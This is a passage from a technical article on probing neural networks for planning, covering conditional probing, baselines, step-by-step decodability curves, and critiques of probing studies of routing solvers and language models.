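The estimated gain can be negative even though the true gain can't. Adding 128 hidden numbers to two baseline features gives the probe many more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. If the hidden state of the copying network from the worked example has 128 numbers, 126 of them pure noise, and we fit the probes by ordinary least squares to 1,000 prefixes with normally distributed values, the expected gain on new prefixes is about −0.02, although the true gain is zero. With 10,000 prefixes, it is about −0.002.

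A real gain can shrink in the same way. With only 300 prefixes, the forecasting network's 0.0625 would come out at about 0.015. The zeros in the conditional formula don't correct for this, because a weight multiplied by zero can't overfit. Penalizing large weights or adding data reduces the problem. Refitting the joint probe after shuffling the hidden states between prefixes shows how large the problem is, since any loss relative to the baseline alone is then due to the extra inputs.

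Small discrepancies of this kind also appear in published results. Hewitt and colleagues report 0.18 bits for sentiment in ELMo's earlier context layer with baselined probing and 0.17 with conditional probing, although in theory the conditional figure can't be lower. Estimation error and rounding could easily account for the 0.01-bit difference, so it would be unwise to base an argument on a difference that small.

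Error bars should account for the similarity between prefixes of the same tour. Keeping all prefixes of a map on one side of the split stops the probe from recognising maps, but it doesn't make the test prefixes independent. Suppose a test set has 90 prefixes from each of 1,000 maps, and the probe's errors on any two prefixes of the same map have a correlation of 0.5. The 90,000 prefixes then give about as much precision as 2,000 independent ones, and error bars that ignored the correlation would be nearly seven times too narrow. Garg had the same problem in Othello, with eight positions from each game and 64 squares in each position. He split the data by game and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole test games. A tour study could resample whole maps and recompute the gain each time, which would also account for testing both probes on the same prefixes.

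Even with good error bars, a gain of zero does not establish that the hidden state and the remaining length are independent given the baseline features. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test for this works in general when the features are continuous. Any test that keeps its false-alarm rate below, say, 5 per cent for every conditionally independent distribution will detect real dependence no more than 5 per cent of the time. Roughly, this is because no two prefixes have exactly the same greedy value, so a test has to compare prefixes with similar values and assume that nothing important changes between them. If the only control is discrete, such as the number of stops left, one can test within each value and avoid this problem.

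Shah and Peters propose regressing both variables on the controls, by whatever method suits the data, and testing whether the residuals are correlated. This works if the regressions are accurate enough, for example if both mean squared errors shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. They also warn against testing for every kind of dependence between the residuals. Suppose that, on widely scattered maps, the hidden state and the remaining length both vary more around their predicted values, but independently of each other. The sizes of the residuals are then correlated even though the hidden state adds nothing to a prediction of the length.

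Conditional probing involves the more modest claim that a probe of a stated kind makes smaller errors on new maps with the hidden state than without it. This claim is easier to test, because ordinary statistics can settle it by comparing average errors over enough maps. A gain near zero means that the hidden state added nothing these probes could use beyond these features, though a more flexible probe might still benefit from it.

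## What should decodability look like step by step?

A decodability curve plots a probe's score against the construction step at which researchers read the hidden state. Most of these curves rise. The curve can rise even for a policy that picks every piece at random, because each step fixes a little more of the finished object, so a rise alone doesn't show that the policy is planning.

### Why the ceiling only goes up

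Let $X_k$ be everything known after $k$ steps (the instance and the whole prefix), and let $Y$ be a property of the final object. As with the cap for sampling policies, the highest $R^2$ any predictor can reach is $1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_k)] / \mathrm{Var}(Y)$.

After one more step, $X_{k+1}$ contains all of $X_k$ plus the newest piece. The law of total variance then splits the uncertainty that remained at step $k$ into two parts:

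$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{k+1}) \,\big|\, X_k\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{k+1}] \,\big|\, X_k\big)$$

The second part can't be negative, so the average uncertainty after the next step is never larger than before it. Since $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ stays the same, the ceiling can't fall, and it reaches 1 when the object is complete.

Suppose a policy builds an object from ten pieces and tosses a coin for each, so that the piece adds either 0 or 2 to the total. Each toss has a variance of 1, so the final total has a variance of 10. The running total explains 0.3 of that variance after three tosses and 0.7 after seven. If a hidden state kept only the running total, the decodability of the final total would rise in a straight line from 0 to 1, even though the policy has no plan.

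Under deterministic decoding, the ceiling on decodability is 1 from the start, so a rising curve shows that the property is becoming easier for the probe to extract. This can also happen without a plan, because fewer steps are left to work out.

*LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting language models to follow length instructions, probes for response length at both ends of such a curve. It treats the probe at the first generated token as a test of planning and the probe at the last token as a test of counting. By the last token, the length is completely settled. The first-token score still needs a baseline, because a prompt with a length instruction may already largely specify the length.

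### How a curve can fall

The theorem applies to the full state and a fixed target, but a hidden state can drop information that the full state still contains. For example, the network of Drakulic and colleagues drops the distance travelled. Suppose the lengths of the ten tenths of a tour are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the hidden state encodes exactly the remaining length. The probe's $R^2$ for total length is then 1 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 0 at the end. It falls steadily even though the network forecasts the remaining length perfectly at every step.

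Probing for the remaining length avoids this, but the target changes from step to step. Because the distance travelled is known, the remaining length is exactly as uncertain as the total, but its overall variance shrinks as the tour nears completion. If the unexplained variance falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the variance of the remaining length falls from 5 to 1, the ceiling drops from 0.9 to 0.6.

Raw errors mislead in the opposite direction. *Internal Planning in Language Models* gives the example of a target that is always zero, which a probe can predict perfectly from an uninformative input. Similarly, a probe for remaining length makes tiny errors two stops before the end because the target barely varies there. A study should therefore report the target's variance at each step alongside the $R^2$.

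If decodability dips while the target and the set of objects stay fixed, either the hidden state has dropped some information about the target or the probe has more trouble extracting it, because the partial object itself can't have lost any.

### Four hypotheses and their curves

At each step, a study can plot the $R^2$ of the baseline features, the hidden state, and both together. A fourth curve can show the conditional gain as a share of the variance the baseline leaves unexplained, or as a share of the headroom if the policy samples its choices.

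In another example, the object again has ten pieces but is built deterministically. Each piece contributes two amounts. One has a variance of 0.8, and the baseline features can predict it from the start. The other has a variance of 0.2, depends on the policy's choice, and becomes visible only when the policy adds the piece. All these amounts are independent, so the baseline's $R^2$ is 0.80 before the first piece and rises by 0.02 with each one.

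The table gives values after 0, 2, 5 and 8 pieces for four possible networks. The first network's hidden state has only the baseline's information, and the second's has only the settled part. The third has the baseline's information plus the contributions of the next two pieces. The fourth has the baseline's information until the network has placed three pieces, and everything from then on.

| Hypothesis | $R^2$ of the hidden state alone | Share of what the baseline leaves |
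|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 0.80, 0.84, 0.90, 0.96 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Copying of settled features | 0, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Fixed horizon of two pieces | 0.84, 0.88, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 1.00 |
| Early commitment | 0.80, 0.84, 1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0, 1.00, 1.00 |

The hidden-state curve rises in all four rows, and it rises most for the network that only copies. The share separates the first two networks from the others, but it can rise even when a network isn't looking further ahead. With a fixed horizon, it climbs from 0.20 to 1.00 although the network never looks more than two pieces ahead, because two pieces make up a growing fraction of the pieces left.

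The gain distinguishes a fixed horizon from a commitment. It stays at 0.04 with the fixed horizon until fewer than two pieces remain, whereas with the commitment it jumps to 0.14 after the third piece and then shrinks to 0.04 after the eighth, as the baseline improves. A more direct test is to probe for the piece that the policy will add $j$ steps later. At every step, decodability drops sharply between $j = 2$ and $j = 3$ with a fixed horizon of two, but not with a full commitment.

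The last piece of this imaginary object still involves a real choice, but the last stop of a tour doesn't. Once 99 of 100 stops are in place, every completion rule visits the remaining one and returns to the start. The greedy completion equals the policy's, the baseline's $R^2$ is 1 and the gain must be zero. A clearly positive gain at that step means that the experiment has a fault. (The share becomes 0/0, so its curve should stop earlier.)

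The gap may close well before then. With seven stops left, there are only 5,040 possible orders, so a computer can check them all and the baseline can include the exact best completion. If the policy nearly always finds that completion, the hidden state can add almost nothing to the baseline over the last seven stops.

Molecules have no such forced ending when stopping is one of the policy's actions. A molecule that looks complete may still gain a fragment, and the gap closes only when the policy stops.

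### Comparing one step with another

Networks can store the same information differently at different steps. Suppose a hidden unit equals the final length plus an offset that grows during construction. A researcher fits a probe before the first choice and reuses it halfway through construction, when the offset has grown by one standard deviation of the final length. The reused probe has an $R^2$ of 0, although a new probe fitted there would have an $R^2$ of 1.

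Training one probe on prefixes from every step is less extreme, but it still requires a single readout that works at every step. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes to predict which multiple-choice answer a language model would give after writing out its reasoning. Linear probes on a single token's hidden state performed near chance at all positions, while attention probes, which learn a weighted combination of the hidden states of all the tokens so far, succeeded. A flat curve from the linear probes would have shown only that no single linear readout worked across positions.

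Fitting a new probe at each step avoids the problem but needs more data. A compromise is to fit probes at a few well-separated steps and test each one at all the other steps. A probe's score at its own step shows what information is available there, and its scores elsewhere show whether the network keeps that information in the same form.

The choice of layer can also bias the curve. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) picked the layer that worked best before generation began and used it for every later step, which puts the later steps at a disadvantage. Picking the best layer at each step by its test score would inflate the whole curve. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act or abstain, chooses layers using only the training data.

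Another problem arises when objects differ in length, because late steps then contain only the long ones. Suppose molecules finish with 4, 6, 14 or 16 pieces, each equally often. Final size has a variance of 26, of which 25 comes from the difference between the short pair and the long pair. A hidden unit that only distinguishes short from long therefore predicts final size with an $R^2$ of 0.96 after three pieces. After ten pieces, only the long molecules are still under construction, so the same unit has an $R^2$ of 0 even though the network hasn't changed.

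The ceiling argument doesn't cover this case, since it assumes the same objects at every step. A study can meet that assumption by following only the objects that eventually reach, say, 14 pieces, from their first piece to their fourteenth, but the result then applies only to large molecules. Tours don't have this problem if every map has the same number of stops.

Many studies of text plot the score against the fraction of the response completed, which depends on a final length that nobody knows midway. If the hidden state contains the number of tokens so far, a probe fitted at the halfway mark can predict the final length exactly by doubling that number. Position can also help a probe predict other targets. Afzal and colleagues predict whether a language model's answer to a mathematics problem will be correct, and they cut answers off at 512 tokens. An answer cut off before its conclusion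 is probably wrong, and its halfway mark is at 256 tokens, so position alone may reveal some failures.

### A U-shaped curve in text

Text generation is a useful test case because a language model also builds its output one piece at a time, and more studies have measured it step by step. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced an animal. Small neural-network probes predicted which of four animals would appear, and others predicted whether a model would answer a medical question correctly. For both targets, accuracy was high near the start of the response, lower in the middle and high again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models first outline the response, then concentrate on the next few words, and finally return to a clearer plan.

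A simpler explanation for the U is that the probes transfer poorly to unfamiliar positions. The experiment reused existing probes, applying them at evenly spaced positions. According to the paper's appendix, the training states came from the end of the prompt and from responses cut off several tokens before the key word. The training data may therefore have included many examples from both ends of the response but few from the middle. The published curves don't rule this explanation out, but fitting a new probe at each position would test it.

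The high scores at both ends also need a stronger baseline. Dong and colleagues compare the scores with random guessing, but not with a classifier that reads only the text. One of their example responses introduces "a chatty parrot", and someone who had read as far as "chatty" could make a decent guess at the animal. The text might also explain the high scores at the start, because a story's first sentence may make some animals more likely than others.

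Even a dip that survives new probes wouldn't show that the model had set its plan aside. *Where's the Plan?* gives an example from rhyming couplets, training separate linear probes at each position to predict the last word of the second line. The probes did well at the last word of the first line and, in the largest models, at the line break. They did much worse at the words that followed, although these were closer to the rhyme.

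The study then replaced the hidden states at a single position, in every layer, with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. Replacing them at the last word of the first line switched the ending to the new rhyme in 76 per cent of samples for Qwen3-32B and 75 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. At the line break, the figures were 1 and 2 per cent. Gemma-3-27B was the exception, with 85 per cent at the last word and 67 per cent at the line break. The other models could still use the rhyme while writing the second line because a language model can use the hidden states of earlier words without copying their information into each new one.

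In the Attention Model, the stop embeddings also stay available at every step, so decodability from the context vector could dip while the decoder is still using information stored elsewhere.

### Adding a text-only baseline

Afzal and colleagues compare hidden states with text at every tenth of the response. They probed two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three sets of mathematics problems. The text-only baseline was BERT, which read the question and the answer so far. Both classifiers had to predict whether the finished answer would be correct, and guessing would be right half the time. The table gives some of the accuracies for two of the problem sets, AQuA (algebra) and Cn-k12 (Chinese school exams):

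| Model and problems | Input | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | Hidden state | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| | Text | 53.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 51.7 | 50.6 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | Hidden state | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| | Text | 66.2 | 57.8 | 64.3 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA | Hidden state | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| | Text | 60.1 | 57.8 | 63.7 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

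Before the first token, predictions from the hidden state were better than BERT's predictions from the text in all six combinations of model and problem set, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. This is some evidence that the hidden state contains information BERT can't extract from the question. But BERT is a much smaller and older network, so the gap may only mean that Llama and Mistral are better at reading mathematics.

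On Cn-k12, BERT's accuracy drops from 66.2 to 57.8 per cent when it also gets the first tenth of Llama's answer. With 1,000 test problems, chance accounts for about 3 points either way, so the drop is probably real. The ceiling argument rules out such a drop for an ideal reader, which could simply ignore the added text, so the drop reflects BERT's limits. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer answers, but probably not when it got only the first tenth.

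When the baseline gets worse, the hidden state looks better by comparison. On Llama's AQuA answers, the hidden state's lead over the BERT baseline grows from 6.5 points at the start to 18.8 at the end, and nearly 3 of those about 12 extra points come from BERT getting worse. A fairer baseline would also try classifiers on shorter versions of the text and keep whichever works best on validation data.

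The hidden-state probes also have unexplained dips. On AQuA, they lose 8.5 points for Llama and 10.3 for Mistral after the first tenth of the answer, then recover by the second tenth. Afzal and colleagues generated the answers deterministically, so the question already determined whether each answer would be correct, and the dips must come from how the networks store the information at that point or from how well the probes fit.

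Mistral's AQuA answers show why a text baseline is needed at every step. From 60 to 90 per cent of the way through the answers, BERT does slightly better than the probe. Afzal and colleagues found that Mistral's wrong answers often include questions about whether the options contain a mistake, which BERT could detect from the wording. The probe scores 80.2 per cent on the complete answers, the highest in the table, but by then the model has no choices left to anticipate.

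The text reader's task also matters. Boppana and colleagues gave partial chains of reasoning to another language model and asked which answer the writer had settled on. On MMLU-Redux, fairly easy knowledge questions, probes predicted the final answer accurately from the start of the reasoning, while the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, the probes started much lower. In DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models tested, probe and reader accuracy then rose at nearly the same rate.

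The early gap on the easy questions may well reflect an early commitment, but it shows only how much earlier a probe could predict the answer than the text revealed it. The reader could answer "N/A" when the reasoning didn't yet support a choice, an option Boppana and colleagues included to discourage it from solving the question on its own. A baseline for lookahead would make the reader guess every time, and on an easy question it would often guess correctly before any reasoning appeared.

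The same issue affects claims about decisions to use a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report that a linear probe can predict whether a model will call a tool, in some cases before the model writes any reasoning. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction changed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. This is better evidence that the information affects behaviour than a probe score alone, but it doesn't show how much of the decision a reader could have predicted from the request.

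*Why2Speak* measures this for decisions about whether to intervene. Its text baseline is a linear classifier that uses only word frequencies in the prompt, with rarer words weighted more heavily. Probes on the hidden state beat this classifier only modestly before the reasoning starts, but by a wide margin after it. Much of the early score could therefore be achieved from the prompt's wording alone. The later margin is harder to interpret because the model had by then also written its reasoning, which was not part of the classifier's input.

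### How far ahead?

One can also fix the step and plot decodability against how far ahead the probe predicts. In the couplets of *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. At that distance, the study's probes on general text no longer beat predictions based on word frequencies. The probes at the line break did far better, but the first line had already narrowed the choice of rhyming word. A pronouncing dictionary and the last word of that line would give the rhyme without any network, so a fair baseline for couplets has to include that word.

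*Internal Planning in Language Models* measures the horizon without training probes on labels. It compresses the prompt's hidden states into one of 256 codes and the last-layer state at each generated token into one of 64, then estimates the mutual information between the two codes. For sequences from an artificial grammar, this information falls to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. A larger network shows the same rapid decay, and training the network to predict several tokens at once slows the decay only slightly.

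A path-finding task gives a different curve. The network receives the edges of a graph in random order and has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. In the short version, which has two intermediate nodes, the prompt's hidden states contain more information about the second intermediate node than the first. In the long version, which has four, the information stays fairly high along the whole path. The study suggests the network may work backwards from the goal, and also notes that the edges leave less uncertainty about the last node.

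The way the study generates its graphs lets us estimate how much a simple lookup would achieve in the short version. The intermediate nodes have random labels from a set of 26, so each carries about 4.7 bits of uncertainty. The goal always has exactly two neighbours, both on correct paths, so listing them leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the second intermediate node. The start has at least four neighbours, so listing them leaves at least 2 bits about the first. A network that only looked up the neighbours of both ends would therefore have more information about the second node than the first, without working out a path. The same lookup can't explain the long version as easily, because the middle nodes there aren't adjacent to either end.

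The path-finding results also complicate the idea of early commitment, because they show that a hidden state can contain information about possible continuations before the network has settled on one. Each short graph has two correct paths, and the prompt's hidden states contained about 7.6 times as much information about the correct path the network didn't take as about a decoy path. In the long version, the ratio was 1.45.

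For comparison, the study trained a separate probe for each distance on the grammar task. The probes were clearly better than chance only for the next token, and the results beyond that were inconclusive. This may be due more to the probes than to the network, since each probe took all the prompt's hidden states as input, more than 100,000 numbers. Mutual information also can't exceed the entropy of the code at the later token, so part of any fall in the mutual-information curve could come from less varied codes.

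Predictable output similarly raises a probe's score. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared a base language model with a version trained on human preferences. Linear probes predicted the preference-trained model's next few words more accurately, which Li and colleagues attribute to that model's more predictable text. When they sampled 100 responses to the same prompt, the responses overlapped most near their beginnings and ends. A probe's accuracy on upcoming words could therefore follow a U shape across the response simply because the middle is harder to guess.

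## What have probes of trained routing solvers shown against these baselines?

A policy that builds near-optimal tours must often pass over the nearest stop for a better one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a probe could distinguish these two stops using the embeddings of AM, POMO and LEHD. They conclude that all three networks have learned to avoid short-sighted choices, but the probe may have had an easier way to tell the stops apart.

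### The optimal next stop or the nearest one

Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 random maps each for 20, 100 and 200 stops. For each map, they used the optimisation program Gurobi to find the shortest tour. They also ran the nearest-stop rule from every possible starting stop and kept its best tour. They then compared the two tours choice by choice to find a stop after which the tours differ. In their example, the optimal tour goes from stop 4 to stop 3, while the nearest-stop tour goes to stop 5.

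Such a disagreement gives two examples, 4–3 labeled "optimal" and 4–5 labeled "greedy". The probe must predict the label from the embeddings of the link's two stops. Because a map can have several optimal tours, Zhang and colleagues checked the labels by solving the map again, once with the link 4–5 forced and once with 4–3 banned. The best tour got longer in both cases.

The table gives the AUC for each network. In the columns marked "products", the probe also receives the products of the two stops' embedding entries, as in the distance experiment:

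| Embeddings | 20 stops | 20 stops, products | 100 stops | 100 stops, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, before any attention layer | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AM, last encoder layer | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| POMO, last encoder layer | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The products help AM and POMO more than LEHD, probably because AM and POMO score a candidate by multiplying its vector by another vector, while LEHD applies a linear layer to the candidate's embedding.

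On 100 stops, the networks rank the same by probe score as by tour quality, with LEHD best and AM worst. The ranking stays the same when networks trained on 100 stops process maps of 200. A version of POMO trained to imitate solutions scored about the same as the usual one, 0.81 against 0.80 on 100 stops, so the training signal doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between networks.

The scores also rise with depth. On 100 stops, with products, AM's score rises from 0.68 after its first attention layer to 0.76 after its last, and POMO's rises from 0.71 to 0.80. The score for LEHD's decoder rises from 0.73 to 0.85, with a slight dip over the last two layers. Over the same layers, the $R^2$ for the distance between the two stops falls, most clearly in POMO, where it drops from 0.99 to 0.90. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks represent distances in their early layers and strategy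 in their later ones.

The scores of AM and POMO rise fastest in the early epochs, when their tours also improve fastest. LEHD's score is at its peak from the start of the training curve.

Zhang and colleagues support their conclusion with two controls. A probe given only the distance between the two stops has an AUC of 0.64, which they regard as close to guessing. A probe on AM's initial embeddings, with products, predicts distance fairly well but separates optimal from greedy stops with an AUC of only 0.52. They argue that distance therefore can't explain the AUC of 0.86, and that a network whose embeddings separate the two classes must have learned something about the optimal tour.

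### A simpler explanation for the score

The greedy example is always the nearest unvisited stop and the optimal example never is, so a probe that detects only whether a candidate is the nearest could separate the two classes without any information about the optimal tour. This objection is an inference from how Zhang and colleagues describe their data. They do not report a probe on neighbour rank, which would test it.

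The distance control doesn't rule this out, because a distance on its own doesn't show whether a stop is the nearest. Take two maps:

| | Distance to the nearest stop (greedy) | Distance to the optimal next stop |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded map | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Sparse map | 0.12 | 0.15 |

A probe that predicts "optimal" for longer distances ranks three of the four optimal–greedy pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. It misranks the optimal example at 0.08 on the crowded map against the greedy example at 0.12 on the sparse one. If the probe can subtract the distance to the nearest stop, both greedy examples become 0, both optimal examples become 0.03, and the AUC rises to 1.

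That subtraction is linear, so a linear probe could do it if the embeddings contain the distance between the two stops and the spacing around the current one. Attention layers mix information between stops, so they could plausibly compute this spacing. In AM and POMO the spacing would be imperfect, because their stop embeddings don't encode which neighbours the tour has already visited. An AUC well above 0.64 but below 1 would then be unsurprising.

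The control with the initial embeddings is also weaker than it looks. Squared distance depends on the squares of each stop's coordinates as well as on products between the two stops, but the probe receives only the products. On maps of 20 stops, its distance predictions have a root-mean-square error of 0.13, while the nearest stop is typically only about 0.11 away if the map is a unit square. Exact distances gave an AUC of 0.64, so the fall to 0.52 probably reflects how poorly these embeddings represent short distances.

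Zhang and colleagues' test does not distinguish good alternatives to the nearest stop from bad ones. In the earlier line example, the van at 0 still had to visit 1, −1.5 and 4 before returning to 5. Avoiding the nearest stop correctly rules out 1, but it allows 4 as well as −1.5. Going to 4 first makes the remaining route at least 16 long, compared with 10 under the nearest-stop rule and 8 for the best route. A network that has learned only to avoid the nearest stop would therefore pass the test and still build poor tours.

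A stricter test would hold neighbour rank constant. For example, every candidate could be the second-nearest stop, with half of them next on the optimal tour and half not, so that rank alone would have an AUC of 0.5. The baseline features should include the distance, the local spacing, and the length of the greedy completion after moving to the candidate. In the line example, this last feature is enough to identify the best first move, because the nearest-stop rule finishes optimally once the van has gone to −1.5.

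The layer and training curves don't settle the matter, because working out whether a stop is the nearest requires comparing several distances, and the result could also become easier to decode with depth and training. LEHD's immediate peak makes an untrained-network control especially important, but the paper reports none. The early rise in AM and POMO is better evidence that training contributed something, but it doesn't show that the models learned about the optimal tour.

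Zhang and colleagues also probed DIFUSCO, a diffusion network that doesn't choose stops one after another. The probe's AUC rose from 0.49 on the initial embeddings to 0.73 after twelve layers. A network can therefore do fairly well on this test without having any later choices to anticipate.

None of this means the solvers are short-sighted. LEHD's tours on 100 stops average 0.57 per cent longer than the best known ones, so it must avoid many of the nearest-stop rule's mistakes. It is unclear whether the probe score reveals anything beyond that.

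### Reading a choice just before the network makes it

For LEHD, part of the high score may come from where the probe sits. After the last decoder layer, LEHD converts each candidate's embedding into a single score with a linear layer, and these scores determine the next stop. A linear probe on the same embeddings could largely copy that layer. Since LEHD usually chooses well, its own scores should usually favour the optimal stop over the greedy one. (They need only be comparable within a map, which may be why a probe that pools many maps doesn't get closer to 1.)

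Zhang and colleagues go beyond probe scores by examining the probe's weights. They call this Coefficient Significance Probing, and use it to find which of the embeddings' 128 dimensions matter most. For LEHD, dimensions 31 and 97 of the candidate's embedding had the largest weights in the optimal-or-greedy task. They then altered the final embeddings and let the network build tours on 100 stops:

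| Change to LEHD's final embeddings | Average excess over the best known tours |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Keep only dimensions 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Keep only dimensions 32 and 97 | 0.75% |
| Keep only dimensions 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
| Set dimensions 31 and 97 to zero | 60.43% |
| Set dimension 31 to zero | 0.90% |
| Set dimensions 98 and 126 to zero | 0.62% |

This is much stronger evidence that LEHD's choices depend on these dimensions than an AUC would be. But dimension 31 is largely replaceable, as the results for 32 and 97 show. Only a linear layer separates these embeddings from the decision, so the experiment shows where the network represents its next choice but doesn't test whether the network also represents the ten choices after that.

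The same two dimensions kept the largest probe weights when a LEHD network trained on 20-stop maps processed 100-stop maps, whereas the leading dimensions in AM and POMO mostly changed. Adding a penalty that encourages sparse embeddings cut LEHD's excess on 200-stop maps from 0.86 to 0.73 per cent at one strength, but a higher strength raised the excess on a standard collection of maps from 5.26 to 8.61 per cent.

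In all three networks, most of the statistically significant weights in this task are on the candidate's embedding rather than the current stop's. This is probably due largely to the design of the data. Each current stop appears once with each label, so its embedding can't predict the label by itself and can only help the probe adjust for differences between maps. But LEHD shows the same pattern when the probe predicts distance, where the design of the data doesn't require it.

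The design also limits what we can learn about the glimpse, the vector in AM and POMO that depends on which stops the tour has visited. Adding the glimpse to the stop embeddings changed the AUC by about 0.01 at most. The two examples from a map have the same current stop, so they should share a glimpse too, and it should add little to a linear probe. The glimpse could therefore contain a good forecast of the remaining length without changing the AUC.

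In LEHD's last layer, a linear probe predicts the distance between the current stop and a candidate with an $R^2$ of 0.94, but the distance between two candidates with an $R^2$ of only 0.09. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LEHD focuses on the current stop's relationship with the others. The low score doesn't rule out a stored route, because the layer may hold information about the candidates in a form that this probe, which had no product terms, can't use. Adding product terms to a probe of AM's last layer raises its $R^2$ from 0.25 to 0.93.

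### Routes with limited capacity

Zhang and colleagues also probed networks trained on a problem with several routes, where each stop has a demand and vehicles have limited capacity. The input already determines the sum of two stops' demands. A linear probe predicts this sum perfectly from the initial embeddings, because demand is one of the three numbers the network receives for each stop.

Whether two stops belong to the same route is more interesting because it depends on how a good solution divides the whole map. The labels came from HGS, a strong heuristic solver. On 100 stops, with products, AM's AUC rose from 0.58 before the attention layers to 0.93 after them, while the distance between the stops gave an AUC close to 0.5.

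A baseline for direction is missing here. Good routes often fan out from the depot, so two stops that lie in the same direction are more likely to share a vehicle. Distance doesn't capture this, because stops in the same direction can be far apart. A probe on the angle between the stops, as seen from the depot, would show how much of the 0.93 remains to be explained.

AM also scored higher than LEHD (0.86) and POMO (0.80), although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the best solver for this problem. This makes the agreement between probe scores and tour quality on ordinary tours less persuasive, and that agreement involved only three networks.

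### Adding a raw-map baseline and an untrained network

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026) include both of these controls in *Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support*. They trained networks similar to AM on maps of 100 stops and used the final encoder embeddings to predict which stop, if removed, would shorten the optimal tour the most, and which link in that tour, if unavailable, would lengthen it the most.

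These questions are about the map's structure rather than the next move. To label one map, they solved it exactly, then solved it again with each stop removed or link forbidden in turn, for a total of 101 solutions. They did this for 3,000 maps in the first task and 1,000 in the second, and kept the training and test maps separate.

The simple formula for stops picks the one farthest from its nearest neighbour. For links, it finds the cheapest detour through a third stop and picks the link whose detour costs the most. The repair methods start from the optimal tour. One removes a stop and joins its two neighbours, and the other replaces a link using the best 2-opt move. The transformer probe is a small attention network that compares all the candidates on a map. The table gives the percentage of test maps on which each method's first choice was correct, where guessing would be right 1 per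 cent of the time:

| Method | Best stop to remove | Most critical link |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| Repair of the optimal tour | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Transformer on map features | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 15.8 | 13.0 |
| Transformer probe, untrained network | 50.3 | 22.0 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Transformer probe, trained network | 61.5 | 46.2 |
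| Trained network combined with a baseline | 65.3 | 73.0 |

Training the solver raises linear-probe accuracy by 25.5 points for stops and 28.0 for links, whereas in the SynFlowNet study, probes on trained and untrained networks scored almost the same. With transformer probes, the gain for stops shrinks to 11.2 points, because a more flexible probe can work out much of the answer from the untrained network's embeddings.

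For stops, the transformer on map features is a stronger baseline than the untrained network. It receives each stop's coordinates and the distance to its nearest neighbour, and scores 57.7 per cent. The trained network scores only 3.8 points higher. With 250 test maps, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

For links, the trained network beats the map features by 32.2 points, but the map features are a poor baseline. They include the coordinates of both ends of every link in the tour, and therefore of every stop on the map. The detour formula scores 54.0 per cent using only those coordinates, so the information is available, but the transformer failed to learn how to use it from 800 training maps. This information is easier to extract from the trained network, but even there the best probe, a simpler set-based model, scores only 51.0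 per cent.

The combined scores are the closest these experiments come to conditional probing. For stops, Narad and colleagues raised accuracy from 57.7 to 65.3 per cent, or 19 more correct answers on the 250 test maps, by taking a weighted average of the scores from the trained network and the map features. This average also did slightly better than the repair method, and it did not require a solved tour. For links, they combined the trained network with 2-opt repair and improved on repair alone by 6 points, or six more correct answers on the 100 test maps.

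Some of these gains may come from averaging two imperfect predictors. A useful control would combine the same baseline with a probe on the untrained network. Narad and colleagues don't report this control, so we can't tell how much of the combined gain comes from training.

Probe accuracy tended to rise as the solver improved. Across saved versions of the three network sizes, the rank correlation between tour quality and the linear probe's accuracy was 0.90 for stops and 0.69 for links. The pattern was less consistent within a single network. For links, the smallest network's correlation was −0.45, because its probe accuracy rose early and then declined slightly while its tours kept improving. Its probe accuracy still rose overall, from 19 to 26 per cent.

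In earlier work, Narad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features without choosing a target first. These networks learn to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers can then examine when each feature is active and try to interpret it. The features still need to be compared with a baseline. For example, a feature that responds to isolated stops may add little information beyond a stop's distance from its nearest neighbour.

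### Embeddings from before the first choice

Like AM and POMO, the networks of Narad and colleagues compute their stop embeddings before choosing any stop, so probes on these embeddings test for information about the map, not about a half-built tour. A high score therefore can't come from copying the distance travelled, but it could still come from a target that is easy to predict from the map.

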